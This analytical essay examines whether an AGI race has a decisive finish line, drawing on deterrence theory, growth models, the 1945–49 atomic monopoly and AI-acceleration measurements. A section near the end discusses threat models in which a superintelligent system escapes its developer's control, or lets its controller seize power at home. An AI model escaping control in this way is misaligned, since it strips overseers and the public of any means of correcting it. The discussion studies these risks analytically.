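*Situational Awareness*, a widely cited series of essays published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that arriving first would bring a decisive advantage. One of the essays, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that software is easy to copy. A human researcher takes decades to train, but a company with one AI system that can do research can run as many copies as its computers allow. Aschenbrenner estimated that a leading lab, which then had a few hundred researchers, might soon run the equivalent of 100 million. The copies could all work on improving AI, and each improvement would make them better researchers.

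He guessed that a million times more research effort would make progress only about ten times as fast, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments. Those experiments need computing power, and copying the researchers does not create more of it.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, extends the argument to weapons. If military research also ran ten times as fast, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

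He thinks such a lead would overcome even nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists several other works that express this worry, including *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

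The Gulf War is poor evidence for the claim about nuclear weapons, because Iraq had none. The coalition had also spent years building its weapons and training soldiers to use them, and a sudden lead in research would not replace that work.

### Why nuclear retaliation might survive AGI

James Fearon, who built the model in which states choose whether to arm, argues that AGI would not let its owner conquer a nuclear-armed state. He makes the case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation collection.

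A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so its safety no longer depends on having the larger army or economy. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. AGI would change this only if its owner could destroy almost all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

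A surprise attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right. If an enemy has 100 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance that none survives is 37%. If the chance for each weapon is 95%, it falls to 0.6%.

The attacker could not know beforehand which of these figures was right, because nobody can rehearse a first strike against a real enemy. AGI could run better simulations, but they would still depend on untested assumptions about how equipment and people would work together. The defender could add to the doubt by using decoys or moving its weapons at random. Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to give a leader high confidence in such an attack if the enemy has deployed its nuclear forces well.

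An attacker that disrupted the defender's communications with a cyberattack would have to follow it with something more permanent, since the defender could eventually repair them. The defender could also disconnect its nuclear systems from outside networks and rely on printed codes.

Missile defence has a different weakness, since nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. A country that feared a perfect shield could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or release underwater drones near its ports. Partly because it worries about American defences, Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

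Nuclear weapons also limit what the owner of AGI could get by making threats. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make it give up its nuclear programme.

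### How strong the objection is

The answer depends largely on how quickly each side can act. A defender might need years to build new submarines or torpedoes, and a leader whose research ran ten times as fast might not give it that long. Fearon accepts that such delays could matter for conventional missile forces. But the leader would face delays too, since it would have to manufacture its sensors, drones and interceptors and learn to use them together. The defender could also try to smuggle in a bomb, which requires much less new technology than the leader would need to stop every smuggled bomb.

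Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge what superintelligence could do. They suggest that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a reason to be less confident in Fearon's conclusion, but it doesn't support the opposite conclusion. Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders, though he considers such an AI fanciful.

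His argument is also narrower than the winner-take-all assumption. It applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, and most countries have none. He expects AGI to help its owner fight non-nuclear opponents and perhaps seize territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. The argument does not cover whether one company could take a whole market.

### Dominance without an invasion

A country might not need to conquer anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative analysis from an AI research organisation, considers whether the leader in AI could simply become much richer than everyone else. If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. But if AI and robots can do all work, a country can invest its output in more workers, who produce more output, and its growth rate may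 rise as its economy gets bigger. In the analysis, output at time t follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose one economy starts at 60, the other at 40, and k is 0.001 per year. The larger economy has 60% of their combined output at the start, 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16½. The equation cannot hold for long after that, because it soon predicts infinite output, and Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

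Trade weakens the argument. If the United States had 25% of world output and the other countries traded freely with one another, those countries would act as one larger economy and outgrow it. The leading country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, and a large lead in AI might bring the United States above half on its own.

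Copying is a more serious obstacle. Followers can buy, steal or reverse-engineer technologies that the leader had to discover. American AI companies would also profit from selling their services abroad. An AI system might, for example, show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. Forethought thinks one country could outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop such copying and gave up some short-term growth to do so.

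A temporary lead could still bring a lasting advantage if the leader used it to claim scarce resources. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was ahead when it became practical to collect the rest might claim most of it and keep that share after its rivals had caught up in technology.

A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Forethought puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of robots and factories would have to double them every month to exceed that total within nine months, before a rival caught up. Forethought estimates that the doubling time soon after AGI would be about a year, though according to a later note on the page, further progress in AI software might shorten it.

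The owner of the best AI might also gain power over countries that depend on it. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* suggests that the owner could demand land, a military base or a resource from a customer that could not do without its models. Nuclear weapons are of limited help to such a customer, because a threat of nuclear war can prevent an invasion but is hard to believe in a dispute over access to software.

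These routes are slower than a surprise attack and give rivals more time to respond. They also depend on whether a lead grows once rivals have the technology too.

### When a lead grows and when it fades

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models this question for two economies, one of which reaches AGI between 3 and 24 months before the other. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. If hardware is not a limit and the head start is over, the first two gaps change according to

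dx/dt = βz − ax

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, each measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. The coefficients a and b measure how quickly each gap would close by itself as the follower copies and catches up. Wider use generates experience and data that improve the leader's AI, and β is the strength of this effect. Better AI also spreads more widely, with strength ρ.

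The equations have the same form as Richardson's, and the same condition determines the outcome. Both gaps close if ab is greater than βρ and grow if ab is smaller. The table shows a leader that is twice as far ahead in both quality and use when its head start ends, with a and b both set to 0.2 per year.

| Years after the head start | Leader's level relative to the follower's, β = ρ = 0.1 | Leader's level relative to the follower's, β = ρ = 0.3 |
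|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 1.1 | about 170 |

The lead in the last column grows even though AI does not improve itself. If AI does improve itself, a better system makes the next one come sooner, which can make *a* negative. The gap in quality then widens even without wider use. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen coefficients. The lead faded in 21% of runs. In 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the other 28%, the gap did not close, but the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead faded, but it made hundredfold gaps more common. In economies that could invest quickly, these gaps appeared in 46% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month head start.

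These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the coefficients, so they are not forecasts. The range for the coefficient a gave an intelligence explosion a chance of about 63%, and 96% of the hundredfold gaps occurred in runs with an explosion. About 78% of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who gave an explosion a 20% chance would therefore put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20%.

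An explosion also makes it harder for the follower to recover. Sytsma tested a package of measures to slow the leader's research and its access to hardware, beginning when the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The medium-strength version prevented a hundredfold gap in 6% of cases with an explosion and 67% of cases without one. The model assumes that AGI can do all human work and that its owner never loses control of it.

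### How long leads last in 2026

Leads among publicly released AI models are short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, *The Epoch Brief*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that the model had scored 174 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

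According to Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point lead was worth about four months of progress. OpenAI closed that gap in about a week because it already had another model on the way. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the strongest American models.

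This counts against any company being far ahead now, but it may not be a good guide to what happens after AGI. The leading labs have stronger models that they have not released, so one company can be ahead of another even when their public models look level. A lead of a given number of months also becomes a larger lead in capability when progress speeds up. At 14 points a year, a four-month lead is about 5 points. At ten times that speed, it would be about 47 points, or more than three years of progress at the present rate.

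Copying the leader may also become harder. Forethought points out that OpenAI helped others reproduce its o1 model just by announcing it and showing how its performance rose with more computing. Companies that sell access to a model also let rivals train on its answers. A lab that kept its best system for its own research would give away less. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter added that spying and leaks happen at human speed, which might be too slow if AI improves within weeks.

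A leader would lose most of its software advantage at once if a rival stole its automated researcher, though the rival would still need enough computers to run it. Aschenbrenner warned in *The Free World Must Prevail* that China could steal one from an American lab and start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with fewer precautions.

Current leads matter mainly because they limit the head start any lab is likely to have. If the top two labs are still weeks apart when AI begins to speed up its own research, the leader will have only weeks to use its advantage before the other has a similar system.

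### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It had reached a clear finish line first, so these four years are a useful test of the winner-take-all assumption.

The bomb helped end the war with Japan but did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union. In 1946 the Soviet government rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted almost a year. The United States responded with an airlift.

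One reason is that the United States had only 9 bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948, and it would have had to fly them to their targets in vulnerable aircraft. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders also chose not to start a war while they had the monopoly, although some people urged them to. The monopoly therefore shows only what one government did with a large advantage, and a more ruthless government might have gained more.

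The lead was also shorter than the United States expected. In 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Spies had given details of the American design to Soviet scientists, whose first bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner compares AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which followed seven years later and was about a thousand times as powerful. He suggests that the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb mattered about as much as the atomic bomb itself. But the American lead in hydrogen bombs, like the earlier lead in atomic bombs, did not last. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design in 1955.

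Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI on the points where Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest. A bomb cannot design a better bomb, and each one needs its own plutonium or uranium, whereas a lab can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it. The comparison is better for the drones, interceptors and robots that AI might design, because somebody would have to build each one.

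### Why belief in a decisive line is enough

A country can act on the prospect of a decisive advantage even if no such advantage exists. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. If a government thinks its rival is about to become far more powerful, it may launch what Mueller calls a preventive attack on the rival's AI programme to stop or delay it.

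Whether a follower sabotages its rival depends on how likely it thinks a decisive advantage is, not on the true chance. Suppose the follower would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive advantage, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival's AGI would provide one. Sabotage has a 40% chance of stopping the project and a 25% chance of starting a war in which the follower would lose 60. The follower expects to gain 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 from sabotage and lose 0.25 × 60 = 15, so it goes ahead. If it thought the chance of a decisive advantage was 30%, it would expect to gain only 12, less than the expected loss of 15, and would hold back.

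The follower in an AI race can attack the leader, whereas a firm that is too far behind in a patent race can only keep spending or quit. Mueller lists data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and researchers as possible targets, and missiles, hacking, sabotage and assassination as possible methods. A covert attack is hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish, although an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI programme in return may not deter it either, because a country that is losing the race has less to lose from such an exchange.

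*Superintelligence Strategy* treats this vulnerability as a possible source of stability. Its proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every major power can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and all of them know it, none has much reason to try, and the others would stop any that did before it reached the finish line.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage makes a race self-defeating. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if China's government understands this, an American project threatens China's survival, and China has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. That reason becomes stronger as the expected advantage grows.

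They consider three reasons why China might not attack a US project to build superintelligence. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have less need to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but this requires a close race, in which neither side has time for precautions. Good security does not solve the problem, since a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack the project.

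Leaders may be more cautious than this argument implies. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would risk nuclear war over a rival's computer research, which looks harmless and which many policymakers still regard as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. China's government may also not believe that arriving first is decisive. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let American companies do so, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use.

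### Whether the winner keeps control

Everything so far assumes that the winner can direct the AI it has built. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions this by comparing AI developers to rival cities, each racing to be the first to pull its own wooden horse through its gates. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities pull is not a good reason to pull faster, because a city learns nothing from it about what is inside its own horse.

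Grace argues more broadly that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward it. The behaviour of AI companies is therefore weak evidence for a winner-take-all prize, since the companies may have misjudged what they will get.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from 2026, turns the objection into a condition. Suppose that winning with a controlled superintelligence is worth W, that losing to one costs the same amount, and that an uncontrolled one costs both sides D. The first superintelligence has a probability p of escaping control, and it prevents any later one from mattering. If neither side builds it, both get zero. A country whose rival holds back expects

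(1 − p)W − pD

from building alone. This is worse than holding back if

p > W / (W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% risk of disaster. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because a country whose rival holds back cannot lose. But if the rival builds, a country does better by building too, because this gives it an even chance of winning without changing the risk of disaster. Above the threshold, the outcome therefore depends on whether each side can trust the other to hold back.

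Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They also argue that a decisive advantage and a loss of control tend to occur together. For one developer to leave every rival behind, its AI would have to improve very quickly, which would give the developer little time to learn how to control each new version. A system that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. On this view, slower improvement would be safer for the winner but would give rivals time to catch up.

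The country that won the race could also be taken over by whoever controlled the system. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overpower foreign armies would give its controller similar power at home. That controller might be one company, one project leader or one part of the security services. A race would favour building the system quickly and secretly, with little outside oversight. A democracy that raced to protect itself from a foreign dictatorship could therefore become a dictatorship itself.

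## Is there a single point that counts as arrival?

In a finish-line model, some event ends the race. For AI, the idea of such an event usually combines three claims. The first is that capability jumps, so a developer goes from ordinary systems to AGI with little in between. The second is that the payoff jumps, even if capability rises smoothly. The third is that rivals can recognise the point when somebody reaches it. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

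### A smooth rise with a sudden payoff

A surprise nuclear attack, the case Fearon considered, shows that gradual progress can sharply change the likely outcome. If the attacker's independent chance of destroying each of 100 enemy weapons rises from 95% to 99.9%, its chance of destroying them all rises from 0.6% to 90%. An improvement of less than five percentage points, with no jump along the way, turns an attack that would almost certainly fail into one that would probably succeed. The attacker might not recognise the change, because it cannot rehearse the strike.

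Suppose AI does a share f of the work in a research project instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, 90% multiplies it by 10, and 99% multiplies it by 100. But if a fifth of the project's original time goes on experiments that extra labour cannot shorten, the project can never run more than five times as fast, however capable the AI becomes.

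A patent race needs only a jump in payoff to have a finish line. The winning firm may learn no more on the last day than on any other, but the patent office gives it exclusive rights to the invention and announces that it has won. AI has no such office, so any jump in payoff has to come from what the technology can do or from how markets and governments respond to it. The rivals have to judge for themselves whether the jump has happened.

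### Candidates for the line

AGI is the usual candidate, but researchers don't agree on how to define it. Scott suggests in *Beyond the Space Race* that people may realise only gradually that AGI has arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition doesn't specify how many jobs count as "most", how reliable the systems must be or how much they may cost to run.

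The AI Futures Project prefers to define its milestones by what a company would choose to give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The project's furthest milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

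Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when AI has roughly doubled the pace of the company's progress.

| Line | What would change on crossing it | How anyone could tell |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, as OpenAI defines it | AI could do most paid work, although companies would still need time to adopt it | Test AI across much of the economy against an agreed pass mark |
| Automated Coder | Coding would limit AI research less, but choosing and running experiments still would | Ask the company whether it would rather lose its engineers or its AI |
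| Doubled pace of progress | Each month of lead would be worth about twice as much capability | Measure progress, then separate AI's contribution from other causes |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Research could go on without human researchers, limited mainly by computing power | Ask the company whether it would rather have AI alone or the best people alone |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI could do all white-collar work | Compare AI with the best experts in every field |

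Some of the lines are defined by what a company would choose, so a company could cross one without any change that outsiders can see. Suppose engineers and AI together produce 10 units of software a month, AI alone would produce 4, and engineers alone would produce 1. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, so it has an Automated Coder. But firing the engineers would cut its output by 60%, so it keeps them.

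The answer to such a question can also change gradually. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best AI agents. That figure could rise to 100% over several years or within a few months, and in either case someone could then announce that AI had crossed a line.

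Benchmarks do not identify a single point of arrival either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had been estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. They now say it is unclear what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, a measure close to the effect they care about.

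### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft once made AGI a finish line in a contract. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI Agreement Officially Dead* (2026). OpenAI's board was to decide when that had happened, but OpenAI had a stake in the decision because declaring AGI would have let it withhold its most advanced systems from its largest investor.

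In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but a company could earn $100 billion from a useful product that falls well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn little because rivals sold something similar cheaply.

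In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft tried a third method, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The verdict now mattered less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI came earlier. But OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI.

Six months later, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped AGI as the finish line in their agreement and used calendar dates instead. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that the AGI clause was gone, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* noted that the term had only a vague definition. The statement by OpenAI (2026) announcing the new terms, dated 27 April, does not mention AGI. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total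 cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

This does not prove that nobody could recognise AGI. The companies had other reasons to renegotiate. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, and the new agreement allowed it to sell all its services through them. But two partners with a lot of money at stake tried using a board, reportedly a profit figure, and then a panel to decide when AGI had been reached, and eventually chose a contract that needed none of them. Governments that wanted to write AGI into a treaty would face the same difficulty with less trust and no court to settle disputes. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, describes companies and countries as running a race with "no clear finish line".

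### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's threshold is a better test of recognition, because it comes with a number and an outside group has checked it. Cotra (2026) summarises the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

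In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. The evaluation group METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

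METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met the doubling threshold.

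The measurements make the disagreement understandable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of work with access to internal data and about 15 employees, put progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. A threshold of 2 lies inside most of these ranges, so whether progress has reached it depends on choices about method.

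Rivals know even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. When the leader has good reason to hide its position, there is unlikely to be an arrival that everyone recognises at once.

### Evidence for a steep stretch

The same evidence is the strongest support for the idea that progress is accelerating. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year.

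Cotra explains why doubling the overall rate of progress would be a larger change than it sounds. Capability grows through both bigger training runs and better methods. If the two normally contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If methods normally contribute twice as much as training runs, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

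Better methods in turn require both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally for research, in which case the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty, a 2- to 3-fold speed-up in methods requires a 4- to 9-fold speed-up in labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10-fold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

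Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which may be only weak confirmation. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that the eightfold rise in the company's engineers' daily lines of code by the second quarter of 2026 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

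*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence. It covers the tasks that OpenAI researchers hand to AI agents. The table shows the share of these tasks that the agents completed without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast improvement, but two dates cannot show whether it is speeding up. The mix of tasks also changed, as The Rundown AI points out, so researchers may just have learned which tasks to delegate. Interviews with OpenAI's researchers are more suggestive. The researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents are moving from writing code to having ideas, the most important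 part of research is becoming less dependent on people.

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in response to METR's assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, had previously given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expect one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

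| Method | Forecast date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in the share of research that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

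The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on data about one company. The full model also failed its latest test. Less than three months earlier, even its fastest version had put the chance of the speed-up that METR appeared to have found at under 4%. Forecasts in this field change a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

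The forecasts, if roughly right, are a reasonable defence of the finish-line models. If progress were slow, years might separate the first automated coder from an AI that outperforms every expert, and the choice of which counted as arrival would matter a great deal. If AI passes both milestones within a year or so, a modeller can treat them as a single finish line without losing much. Even then, rivals a few weeks apart could both be between the two milestones at once.

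### Evidence for gradual change

AI's abilities are uneven, so any single finish line is hard to draw. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that the best models match experts on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes an AI that Anthropic put in charge of a small shop. It invented payment details, so customers could not pay, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not checked what they cost.

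The unevenness persists within AI research itself. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The average over such tasks can rise steadily while the hardest ones still need people. In the simple formula for automated research, those hardest tasks limit the speed of the whole project.

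Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) argues that benchmarks exaggerate how close AI is to working alone. An extrapolation from benchmark results suggested that by September 2026 the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Using the companies' internal data, Naam estimates that the real figure was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of this gap comes from comparing different models, but when Naam matched the models, the extrapolations were still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

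Some of the tasks that researchers give agents may be impossible or too badly described for anyone to do, which would make 80% reliability hard to reach at any task length. By OpenAI's own figures, its agents manage tasks of 12 minutes at an 80% success rate and two to four hours at 46%. A definition of arrival that doesn't specify the required reliability could therefore leave the date uncertain by years.

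Broad measures of AI capability have mostly risen without large jumps. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jump. Epoch AI's index has also climbed steadily, without a large jump even at the November 2026 record.

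Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see Claude Mythos Preview as a single step up, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in Mowshowitz's view, makes that reading untenable. A rival without access to those models might reasonably mistake an acceleration for a one-off jump.

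Slow adoption makes a sudden economic payoff less likely. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which programmers produced more code but did not finish more software, because human reviewers could not keep up with the AI-written code. Graylin says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the US military can take over 12 months to approve a model for sensitive work. American forces reportedly used a 20-month-old model to plan recent operations against Iran.

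Sales have grown less gradually. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold at the time of writing in 2026. But the total can accelerate even if no single company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

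Slow adoption by customers is also weak evidence of how quickly a new model changes a developer's own research. A lab can use the model on the day training ends, without waiting for a regulator or a customer. The payoff could therefore come as a sudden increase in the speed of the lab's research, while the rest of the economy changed gradually.

### Critics of the race metaphor

The US government's AI plan of July 2025 was called "Winning the AI Race". Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, objects in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* that this framing treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner, and argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance. Kahl and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation have also argued that the two countries are competing in several races at once.

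Graylin makes a similar argument and distinguishes four kinds of competition. In a simple race, the first to reach a benchmark wins. In an arms race, rivals keep secrets and try to hold each other back. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners, and a platform race never ends, because success depends on how many people adopt each side's technology. Graylin thinks the United States concentrates on the first two while China does better in the others, by spreading cheap, adequate AI through its factories and abroad. If so, the two countries are pursuing different goals.

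This weakens the case for a single finish line only if the contests are separate. An AI that could do all research might also design the cheapest products and the best factories, and so win the innovation and platform races for its owner. That depends on how large the jump in payoff is, which is disputed. China's interest in practical uses also does not rule out a race to AGI, since Alibaba has announced a large plan for superintelligence.

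In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that the space race had a clear end, when someone planted a flag on the Moon, but they see nothing similar in AI. Knowledge leaks, so a faster leader often speeds up its followers too. On their account, a country could win a lasting victory in a military AI race only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. The finish line would then be a political decision to attack or threaten rather than a level of technology.

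Arbel and Tokson regard self-improving AI as the best argument against their view. They reply that a lasting lead would require exponential growth, whereas technologies usually meet diminishing returns, and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would eventually limit progress. METR later found no obvious bottleneck within a year, which weakens this reply for the near future but does not cover the longer run. Arbel and Tokson also grant that superintelligence might bring enormous strategic advantages, but answer that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless. That may well be true, but it does not rule out a jump in the payoff.

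### If nobody can say the race is over

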